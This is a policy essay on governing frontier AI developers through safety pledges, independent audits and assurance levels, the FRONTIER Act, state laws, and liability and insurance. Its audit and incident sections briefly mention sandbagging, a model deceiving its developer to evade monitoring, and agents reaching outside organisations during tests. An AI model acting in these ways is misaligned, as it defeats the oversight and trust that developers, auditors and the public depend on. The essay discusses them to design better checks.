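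The next test was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and four more joined later. The companies promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. At the end of 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues found 12 frameworks to assess for *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

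The companies' frameworks scored between 8% and 35% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. A company that copied the best existing practice from each of its rivals would still have scored only 52%. Most frameworks did not quantify acceptable risk or state clearly which capabilities would make the company stop development. The companies had never agreed to meet this demanding standard, but the lack of a clear stopping point matters under any standard because stopping was part of what they promised in Seoul.

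The Seoul commitments had an effect. Several companies that had no framework before the summit wrote one, probably because they had a public deadline.

Companies have found it harder to keep a framework strict than to publish one. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Perrigo (2026), in TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, reported that the company had given up its promise not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its leaders argued that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors carried on. The new policy did add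 regular public reports on risk.

One would expect these changes if the companies are in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. A joint pledge such as the White House accord can help only if the companies can check on one another, so the missing date for finishing the audits matters.

### What a broken pledge costs

The usual objection to all these pledges is that a company can break them without penalty. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Alex Pascal, who heads a research centre on the internet and society at Harvard, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the harm (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

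Defenders can answer that a bad reputation is also a sanction, as Bovens acknowledged. But this sanction works poorly when the facts are in dispute. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, because it had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and published safety information only weeks later. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. The episode seems to have done the company little harm, perhaps because few of its users had heard of the commitments.

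Business customers have more leverage because they can refuse to buy, or they can write a pledge into a contract, which a court will enforce. To use that leverage, they need to know what an assessor examined. Desai warns that customers may mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for approval of the whole system. A large bank can employ someone to read the small print, but a district hospital probably can't, and it has little power to renegotiate a frontier developer's standard terms.

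Consumer-protection law makes some pledges legally enforceable, though the companies that made them may not have intended this. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, including by making false promises. In 2012 Facebook accepted an FTC order to settle charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. A developer that announced an external audit and never commissioned one could face a similar case.

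This is the best reply, but it has limits. It is much easier for a regulator to prove that a company failed to hire an auditor than that its controls were not "robust", so the law gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. A company can also rewrite its framework before breaking it. And the FTC has to be willing to act. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that the commission's chairman helps lead the White House task force, which could make enforcement more likely or make the commission reluctant to embarrass its partners. Duball noticed that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

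Pledges can also serve as drafts of later law. Trying a rule voluntarily can show which parts work before a legislature makes them hard to change. The companies that signed the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) intended their commitments to last until regulations covered "substantially the same issues". The 2026 accord also says it may make sense to "codify these steps into laws and regulations". California has already made safety frameworks compulsory for large frontier developers.

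Congress is at an impasse, and no federal draft has become law so far. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" Congress's earlier proposals. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) warns that treating company pledges as a permanent solution could produce a decade of promises with no enforceable accountability. There is a risk even if Congress acts, because whoever writes the first draft of a law has a good deal of influence over the final version. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Cofone, 2026) argues that AI providers, more than regulators, increasingly set the standards by which others measure their systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Bill Gates have all published their views on regulation ahead of the new Congress, and Gates wants a separate AI regulator to enforce the rules.

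## The case for independent audits

The White House accord commits six companies to hiring an outside auditor by the end of 2026, but it does not specify what the auditor should examine or who may read the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had proposed detailed answers eight months earlier. Under its proposal, auditors would check a frontier developer's claims and judge its practices against relevant standards.

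More publication by AI developers would help, but publication alone cannot justify trust. A developer can have good reasons to keep some facts secret. A full account of how it tested a model's knowledge of biological weapons might help someone make one, and a description of its defences might help a thief. The facts it does publish are hard to interpret. If a company reports that its model failed to break into a test network, a reader needs to know how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use, and whether the company ran other tests that it didn't mention. Few hospital managers, for example, could judge the answers even if they had them. Somebody with the right expertise therefore has to read the confidential evidence and publish a conclusion that others can rely on, as financial auditors do for investors.

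Brundage and colleagues also expect audits to reward careful developers. Testing and security cost money, and a careless rival can make the same claims without paying for either. This puts the careful company at a disadvantage as long as customers can't tell the two apart. Other industries have often accepted outside checks only after a disaster. The United States, for instance, began requiring approval for new drugs after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937.

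Under this argument, the hospital manager now has to decide whether to trust the auditor. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard, which showed the danger of auditors depending on a few large clients. They propose a body, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, that would inspect AI auditors and withdraw the credentials of bad ones. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, and these organisations would gain from more demand for audits. Still, the manager's task becomes easier, because an auditor that works for many developers builds up a record, and an inspector can compare its findings with those of its competitors.

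### One audit from start to finish

Suppose the developer of the hospital's model hires an audit firm for several months. Their contract sets the scope of the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose that it cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft or tampering, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. The auditor records anything it leaves out and why. It can also write down its tests and pass marks in advance, so that nobody can adjust them after seeing the results.

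An audit should cover the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can still mislead. A developer may guard its public product well while its own staff use a more powerful version with fewer restrictions. It may loosen a filter or connect the model to a new tool after the tests. It may also leave its training servers poorly secured even if its website is well protected, so a thief could steal the model and run it without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

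The auditor then needs access. Basic access means sending questions to several versions of the model. Deeper access includes the model's weights, as well as versions with the safeguards removed, so that the auditor can test how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed. The auditor may also read incident reports and notes from the meetings where managers approved a release. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises or on monitored laptops. In return, the developer should promise not to look at the auditor's test questions or train models on them. If the developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it.

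During the tests, the auditor probes for dangerous abilities and tries to get past the safeguards. It repeats some of the developer's tests to check whether the developer reported them accurately. It also has to confirm that the model it is testing is the one customers use, and to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The auditor interviews staff to find out how far practice departs from written policy. For example, the policy may let a safety team delay a release even though everyone on the team knows that managers would overrule it.

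The auditor sends its draft findings to the developer, which can correct factual errors, supply missing evidence and dispute the conclusions. The auditor keeps a record of these replies, and an arbitrator can settle any remaining disputes. The developer may also fix problems before the report comes out. This is good for users, but it means a clean report does not prove the developer was careful before the audit.

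The final report sets out the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasons for them and any recommendations. The developer's board and senior managers receive the full report, and in some cases a regulator does too. The hospital would probably see only a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

An audit's conclusions should expire when the conditions behind them change. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking slow-moving matters such as governance in depth once or twice a year, reviewing after each major release or serious incident, and monitoring the product's behaviour automatically. An important change would suspend or downgrade the auditor's conclusion until somebody had reviewed the change. Nobody has yet agreed how large a change must be to count, which is a practical problem for the hospital because its supplier may update the model many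 times between reports.

### Four levels of assurance

Two developers could both truthfully advertise an independent audit even if one answered outsiders' questions for three weeks and the other went through months of interviews and document checks. The proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) would show that difference. The last column of the table gives the estimates Brundage and colleagues made in January 2026. All except the AAL-1 estimate assumed further investment.

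| Level | Time | Typical access | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Questions to several versions of one system; some internal documents | Most of the company's statements | Feasible, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to model internals; test logs, safety documents, decision records and staff | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
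| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Very difficult; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Very little, though a wholly new way of cheating could succeed | Not feasible; possibly late 2027 |

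An AAL-1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and obvious gaps in the paperwork. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did an early audit of this kind when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. If a developer published its best test results and hid the rest, an AAL-1 auditor might well miss it. An AAL-2 auditor, who repeats a sample of the tests and reads the decision records, would have a good chance of noticing.

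Finding a model that the developer has kept secret is harder. At AAL-3 the auditor would use compute accounting, comparing the computing power a company has with the work it has declared. If the company's chips could have done ten units of work in a year and its declared projects account for seven, the auditor needs to know what happened to the other three. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume that a powerful organisation is trying hard to cheat, as rival states might assume of each other.

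The levels measure how well the auditor knows the company, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 auditor could be highly confident that a developer's safeguards were terrible. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. That seems a modest request, since the table shows that a buyer who relies on an AAL-1 report is still relying mostly on the developer's word.

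### Following a framework and having a good one

An auditor can check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, or judge whether the framework is good enough. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares these two tasks to grading an essay. A professor can see at a glance that a student has answered the question, but needs much longer to decide whether the argument is sound.

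Suppose a framework promises a week of attempts to break a model's safeguards before each release. A compliance audit only has to establish that this testing took place. An adequacy assessment has to establish whether a week is long enough to find the serious weaknesses, and whether anyone would delay the release if testers found them. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored have no clear stopping point, and a developer could follow such a framework exactly and pass every compliance audit.

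Compliance audits are still worth having, because an outsider checks each year whether a developer has kept its published promises. Used alone, though, they give the developer a reason to promise less. Adequacy assessments remove that incentive, but they require someone to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is a political decision as well as a technical one.

### How the FRONTIER Act would divide the work

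The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require both kinds of check. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July with four co-sponsors. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
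| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to assess whether the safeguards are adequate |

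The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Like the companies' own frameworks, the bill would give an auditor no reason to examine the hospital's alarm.

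The developer chooses and pays the auditor for the yearly compliance audit, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor reports any material departures from the framework and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. These rules would fill most of the gaps in the White House accord.

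An IVO would need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. To get one, it submits a plan describing its own tests and methods. At least every six months, it reports to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, so the developer cannot soften bad news before it reaches the government. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about the recommendations, and the IVO has another seven to give an opinion on whether that is enough. If the IVO learns something that overturns an earlier favourable finding, it must report this within seven days.

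The Under Secretary must revoke the licence of an IVO that submitted a materially misleading plan, departs from the plan badly enough to impair its work, loses its independence from the AI industry, uses methods that technology has made obsolete, or neglects its other duties. An IVO also loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it can show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer failed to act. This exception gives an IVO a strong reason to report problems in writing.

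The FRONTIER Act treats safeguards as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a simple reading, a model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage would pass if its expected benefits were worth more than $1 billion. A popular model could easily meet this standard, even if most of the benefits went to the developer and its customers while the damage fell on people who had never used the model. An organisation that is good at testing models also has no special skill in estimating their value to society.

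The penalties also have a gap. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million a day, but the bill sets no such fine for a very large developer that follows its framework and rejects the IVO's advice to improve it. The Under Secretary could, however, write regulations that make some corrections compulsory. The remaining pressure comes from publicity and from the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Ignoring a suspension order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could lead to up to ten years in prison.

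King, who supports the bill, points out two weaknesses in the thresholds. First, a developer has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test, so a research company that had spent well over $10 billion but sold nothing would not count as very large, or even as large, and would not face the yearly audit. Second, the Under Secretary can raise the computing threshold but not lower it, which is a mistake if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation.

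CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company endorsed parts of the bill in September, the first time it had backed a federal requirement for outside audits. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had called an earlier draft "net-negative as written", described the new version as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" (King quotes both remarks). But LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action recorded since its introduction. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

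### Three state laws and the duty to report incidents

Some states have passed AI laws without waiting for Congress. Under SB 53, California trusts developers to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies verify the developers' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as a way to gather evidence while the technology is still changing quickly. SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the main terms of those laws.

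| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Large frontier developers |
| Publication and incident reports | A safety framework and a report on each new model; critical incidents within 15 days | A safety framework; critical incidents within 72 hours | Duties broadly similar to those in the other two states |
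| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |

The Illinois audit is the first of its kind in any state. California and New York depend more on officials to notice when a company departs from its published framework, which may be difficult for an official who has only public documents. Both states can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. For any company above the $500 million revenue threshold, that is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act also allows fines of up to $1 million but counts each day as a separate violation, so a 100-day breach could cost $100 million.

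The California and New York laws also cover less than the proposed audits. Brundage and colleagues find that both laws fully cover information security and partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, but leave out harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

Incident reports matter because they show how the plans in a developer's framework worked in practice. Aviation regulators collect reports of near-misses for the same reason. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good grounds to believe one had occurred. The term covers theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury,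 the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

A company may not know what an intruder took three days after discovering a break-in. California's 15-day deadline allows a more accurate report, but it also gives the intruder 12 more days before the government learns of the break-in. The bill sensibly addresses this by letting developers correct a report later. Members of the public could also submit reports.

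The reports would be confidential, which should make developers more willing to be frank. State attorneys general could opt in to receive them, and Congress would get a yearly summary without company names. But a hospital abroad would learn nothing about its own supplier from this arrangement. Ziosi expects that many governments will want reports of serious harm that a model causes within their borders, and none of these American laws would provide that.

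### Objections to the design

Critics can fairly say that the law would require audits before anyone has agreed how to do them. Brundage and colleagues accept that no detailed set of criteria for frontier AI has general support. The bill would let each IVO propose its own methods and have the Under Secretary approve or reject them, with advice from outside experts. Different IVOs could then try different methods, and Congress would not have to fix today's tests in a statute. King thinks that competition will improve the results, because no developer wants an IVO with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. That is true, but developers choose their IVO and may not want a strict one either. Competition for clients rewards speed and low prices. Rigour depends mainly on the threat of an IVO losing its licence, so if the Under Secretary never revoked one, IVOs would have little reason to be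 strict.

With agreed methods, companies can learn to satisfy a checklist without becoming safer. To guard against this, Brundage and colleagues propose keeping the goals of an audit stable, changing the tests often, and letting auditors follow up anything suspicious, even outside the original plan. This freedom makes audits harder to game, but two auditors may then reach different conclusions about the same company. The proposed inspectors could measure how often this happens by having a second auditor repeat some of the work.

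Jim Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight would begin too late, because the bill doesn't secure records made at the time of each decision or truly independent verification. The complaint about records is strong. The bill makes developers and IVOs keep assessment reports and supporting material for at least five years, but does not expressly require a developer to write down, on the day it releases a model, why it did so. An auditor who arrives ten months later may have to rely on people's memories. The Under Secretary could easily fix this by adding a record-keeping rule to the minimum requirements for frameworks.

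Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the companies the bill covers. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs between $300,000 and $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A company enters the large tier only after spending at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. Three yearly audits at $1 million each would add 0.3% to that. Finding skilled people is likely to be harder than finding the money, because many of those who understand frontier models work for the developers or own shares in them. The bill makes some allowance for this by starting the duty to retain an IVO a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client, though this also means the duty would never begin if no IVO ever qualified.

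The bill also protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits. If a catastrophe happens after an IVO has assessed a model, victims can sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Carelessness isn't enough, and nobody can sue over property loss alone. Without some protection, a small firm might refuse to assess the riskiest models, since one judgment could bankrupt it. Brundage and colleagues support narrow protection for that reason, but warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable. The bill avoids the worst version of that gap because it gives developers no immunity, but it is still generous to IVOs. A careless IVO can lose its licence, which is a serious penalty but doesn't compensate the people who were hurt.

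The most heated argument has been over limits on state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an earlier version of the bill, from June, which a safety group criticised for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against that version's limits on state law. The narrower July bill would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate how hospitals and other deployers use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases.

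The sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Their concern is reasonable, because a developer facing several different audit regimes might spend its effort on paperwork. But the bill does not define "new", so it is unclear whether Illinois could enforce its audit requirement, which it passed in 2026 and which takes effect in 2028. The narrower limit also has no end date, whereas the June version would have lasted three years.

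Timing makes this worse because the bill would restrict the states as soon as it became law, while developers would have up to a year to arrange their first compliance audit and longer to retain an IVO. In the meantime, states could not add protections even though the federal ones would not yet exist. Congress could close the gap by delaying the restriction until the federal audits begin.

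## The case for liability and insurance

Courts can already order an AI developer to pay for harm, whereas a law that requires audits protects nobody until a legislature passes it. Courts in the United States, Britain and other common law countries order such payments mainly under tort law, which judges have built up case by case. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that tort law gives everyone a general duty to take reasonable care, so it already covers frontier developers.

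Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should be the main way of governing AI, because a developer earns the revenue from a risky model while strangers may bear the losses. Economists call such losses externalities, and the textbook remedy is to make whoever created the risk pay for them.

The prospect of paying for harm can change a company's decisions before anyone is hurt. Suppose a fault in the hospital's alarm has a 10% chance each year of causing $50 million in harm, and a $1 million fix would halve that chance. A developer that never pays for harm would lose $1 million by making the fix, while one that always pays would save an average of $2.5 million a year in damages and so have a commercial reason to make it. A government agency would have to discover the fault and write a rule about it to get the same result.

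Van der Merwe and colleagues add that an industry would probably find it harder to influence dozens of courts than a single agency. They would still choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one.

### What a claimant has to prove

Under negligence, a claimant must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused a foreseeable injury. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't settle the question. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly lacked one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

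This gives the voluntary pledges described earlier some legal weight. A claimant could point to a developer's own safety framework, or to a precaution its rivals take, as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

Under product liability, the claimant must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The defect can be a flaw in manufacturing, a flaw in design or a failure to warn. In the United States, the rules vary from state to state and some of the tests resemble negligence, although lawyers often call this area of law strict. It is also unsettled whether software counts as a product.

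Under full strict liability, the claimant needs to show only that the defendant's activity caused the harm. American courts reserve this rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and they rarely add to the list. When deciding whether an activity qualifies, they consider how large the risk is, whether care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much it benefits society. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to apply strict liability to its developers.

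| Rule | What the claimant must prove | The developer's likely defence | What makes proof hard with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Lack of reasonable care, which caused the harm | "We tested it as carefully as anyone could" | The evidence of carelessness is inside the company |
| Product liability | A defect, which caused the harm | "It worked as well as such a product can" | Even a good model makes some mistakes |
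| Strict liability | That the activity caused the harm | "Something else caused it" | Victims may not know which model was involved, or that one was |

If the family in the hospital case sued for negligence and discovered that the developer had skipped a round of tests, they would still have to show that the tests would have revealed the fault and that the developer would then have fixed it or held the product back. Weil has argued that the opacity of AI models makes this so hard to prove that strict liability is the better rule.

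Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), replies that courts have dealt with similar problems before. When a company fails to warn of a danger, nobody can know whether the victim would have heeded a warning, so judges often presume that the victim would have. A court also doesn't have to understand a model's inner workings. It can judge a carmaker by its policies and accident rates, and it can judge a careless driver without studying the driver's brain. Anat Lior, another law professor, similarly tells Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court could reasonably infer fault from the event alone.

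Ramakrishnan would turn this into a general rule. If a model does something that would be a serious crime in a person, or plainly breaks a reasonable expectation of safety, a jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence. That would help the family of someone whom a chatbot had encouraged to commit suicide. It would help the hospital patient's family much less, because every warning system misses some patients and a single missed warning doesn't show that anyone was careless. (If the nurse made a mistake too, the court would also have to divide the blame.)

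Expert witnesses, like independent auditors, are hard to find because so many qualified people have ties to the developers. Some victims never get as far as needing an expert. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may not know that AI was involved.

Negligence law also does little for people who lose only money. Ramakrishnan finds that if a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer would probably have no negligence claim under existing American law. He wants judges to extend the duty of care to cases where an AI does something that would be illegal if a person did it.

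### When the disaster is larger than the company

Liability works worst where the harm is greatest. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $500 billion. The expected harm is $500 million a year. A precaution that costs $200 million a year and halves the chance would reduce the expected harm by $250 million a year, so society should want the developer to take it.

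Now suppose the developer has $50 billion in assets. A court can't collect more than that, so the developer's expected loss is 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million a year. Halving the risk would save the developer $25 million but cost it $200 million, so it won't take the precaution, even if the law is strict and every victim is certain to win.

The precaution cuts the yearly chance by 0.05 percentage points, so it pays for itself only if the company has at least $400 billion to lose. A few technology companies are worth more than that, but a company can put its riskiest work into a subsidiary that owns very little.

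Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability here because a careful company may avoid liability. Suppose the precaution in this example were certain to persuade a court that the developer had been careful. Taking it would then remove the developer's whole expected loss of $50 million, which is twice the saving under strict liability but still far below $200 million. The developer would therefore take a precaution costing between $25 million and $50 million under negligence but not under strict liability. Neither rule would give it enough reason to take one costing more than $50 million.

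After a disaster, a developer that expects to lose everything in court may take new risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

**Compulsory insurance** could close the gap. If the law made the developer insure the full $500 billion, a fair premium would be $500 million a year without the precaution and $250 million with it, leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit. The developer would save $250 million in premiums by spending $200 million, so it would take the precaution.

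This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution and can pay $500 billion. A more realistic requirement of $10 billion in cover would raise the total at stake to $60 billion. The precaution would then save $30 million, which would still not be enough to persuade the developer to take it.

Weil suggests that the required cover should grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither get insurance nor raise enough capital to cover itself would not be allowed to deploy the model. Weil accepts that this is partly regulation. The requirement would give private insurers something close to a veto over deployment, which is odd because they may know less about the model than an auditor does.

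Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators must buy insurance, but their liability is capped. Kierans and colleagues think a similar cap could persuade AI developers to accept certification, although they note that it would not limit the actual damage. Weil rejects this model because a cap leaves the public bearing the worst risks. Engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody yet knows how to do that for an arbitrarily capable AI system.

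Weil's other answer is **punitive damages**, which a court awards on top of compensation. Since nobody can collect for the disaster itself, courts would award damages for the risk of it when a related but smaller accident occurs. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Dividing that sum among the hundred would give each an extra $20 million.

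The same idea applies to the $500 billion disaster. The developer already stands to lose the first $50 billion. No court could collect the other $450 billion, which at a yearly chance of 0.1% is an expected loss of $450 million a year. If a smaller related accident has a 10% chance of happening each year, an award of $4.5 billion whenever one occurs would shift that expected loss back to the developer. If the precaution halves the chance of the smaller accident too, the developer saves $225 million in expected awards and $25 million on the disaster, for a total of $250 million, which equals society's saving.

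| Arrangement | What the developer saves each year | Does it spend $200 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $25 million | No |
| Negligence, if the precaution is certain to satisfy the court | $50 million | No |
| Strict liability with $10 billion of compulsory insurance | $30 million | No |
| Compulsory insurance for the full $500 billion | $250 million | Yes |
| Strict liability with $4.5 billion awards after smaller accidents | $250 million | Yes |

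But the award has to grow as the smaller accident becomes less likely. If the accident had only a 1% yearly chance, the award would have to be $45 billion, nearly everything the developer owns. Below about 0.9%, the developer could not pay it. Weil concedes that the proposal fails if a catastrophe is likely to come without smaller accidents first.

A developer might also prevent the small accidents without making the disaster any less likely. Weil admits this in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* and argues that the award should depend heavily on how closely the two risks are connected, which someone would have to measure.

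There are also legal obstacles. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards many times larger than the compensation. In Weil's example, the ratio is 200 to one. A legislature could relax some of these limits, though probably not the constitutional ones. A jury would still have to decide whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.2% or 0.02%, a difference of $1.8 billion in damages. Weil answers that every AI safety policy depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen how the system failed. That is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, but the probability is still just as hard to estimate.

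### What the new European directive covers

The EU has gone furthest in applying strict liability to ordinary AI products. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. The claimant has to prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the company was careless.

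EU member states must put *Directive 2024/2853* into national law by 9 December 2026 (EU Monitor, 2024). According to the European Parliament's summary, the directive applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after that date, so older software stays under the older rules.

The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The hospital patient's family would still need some evidence that the alarm was worse than it should have been, but they wouldn't have to reconstruct the developer's decisions.

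| The directive compensates | It does not compensate |
|---|---|
| Death and physical injury | Purely financial loss |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Discrimination or invasion of privacy by itself |
| Damage to personal property, even if the owner also uses it for work | Damage to property used only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted personal data | Data used for work, even partly |

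Only people can claim, not companies, and national law decides whether they also receive money for pain and suffering. So a family could claim for a missed alarm. A person denied a loan by a biased credit model could not, nor could a company whose network an AI agent had broken into, though other laws may help them.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such software into a product and sells it can be liable for the software's defects.

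A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove causation in fault-based claims. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The dispute resumed in the European Parliament on 22 October 2026. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed national governments for the withdrawal, saying there had been "big reluctance" among them and no prospect of a deal. He argued that the AI Act and the new product rules already cover part of what the directive would have covered.

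Socialists and Greens want a new liability law. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, says the Act's fines can punish a company without compensating anyone. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants the law to cover testing and development too. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook and that Europe needs less regulation.

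Van Sparrentak's point about testing seems the most important. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had accessed outside organisations during tests. The product rules would fit such an incident poorly, because the system was not yet on the market and the victim was an organisation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. But the national governments that resisted the old law would have to agree to a new one.

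### American lawsuits and two model bills

American courts have decided very little about general-purpose AI. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had used the company's chatbot. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and four related ones. The settlement may have served the families well, but it meant that no court decided whether the chatbot was defective or the companies were careless.

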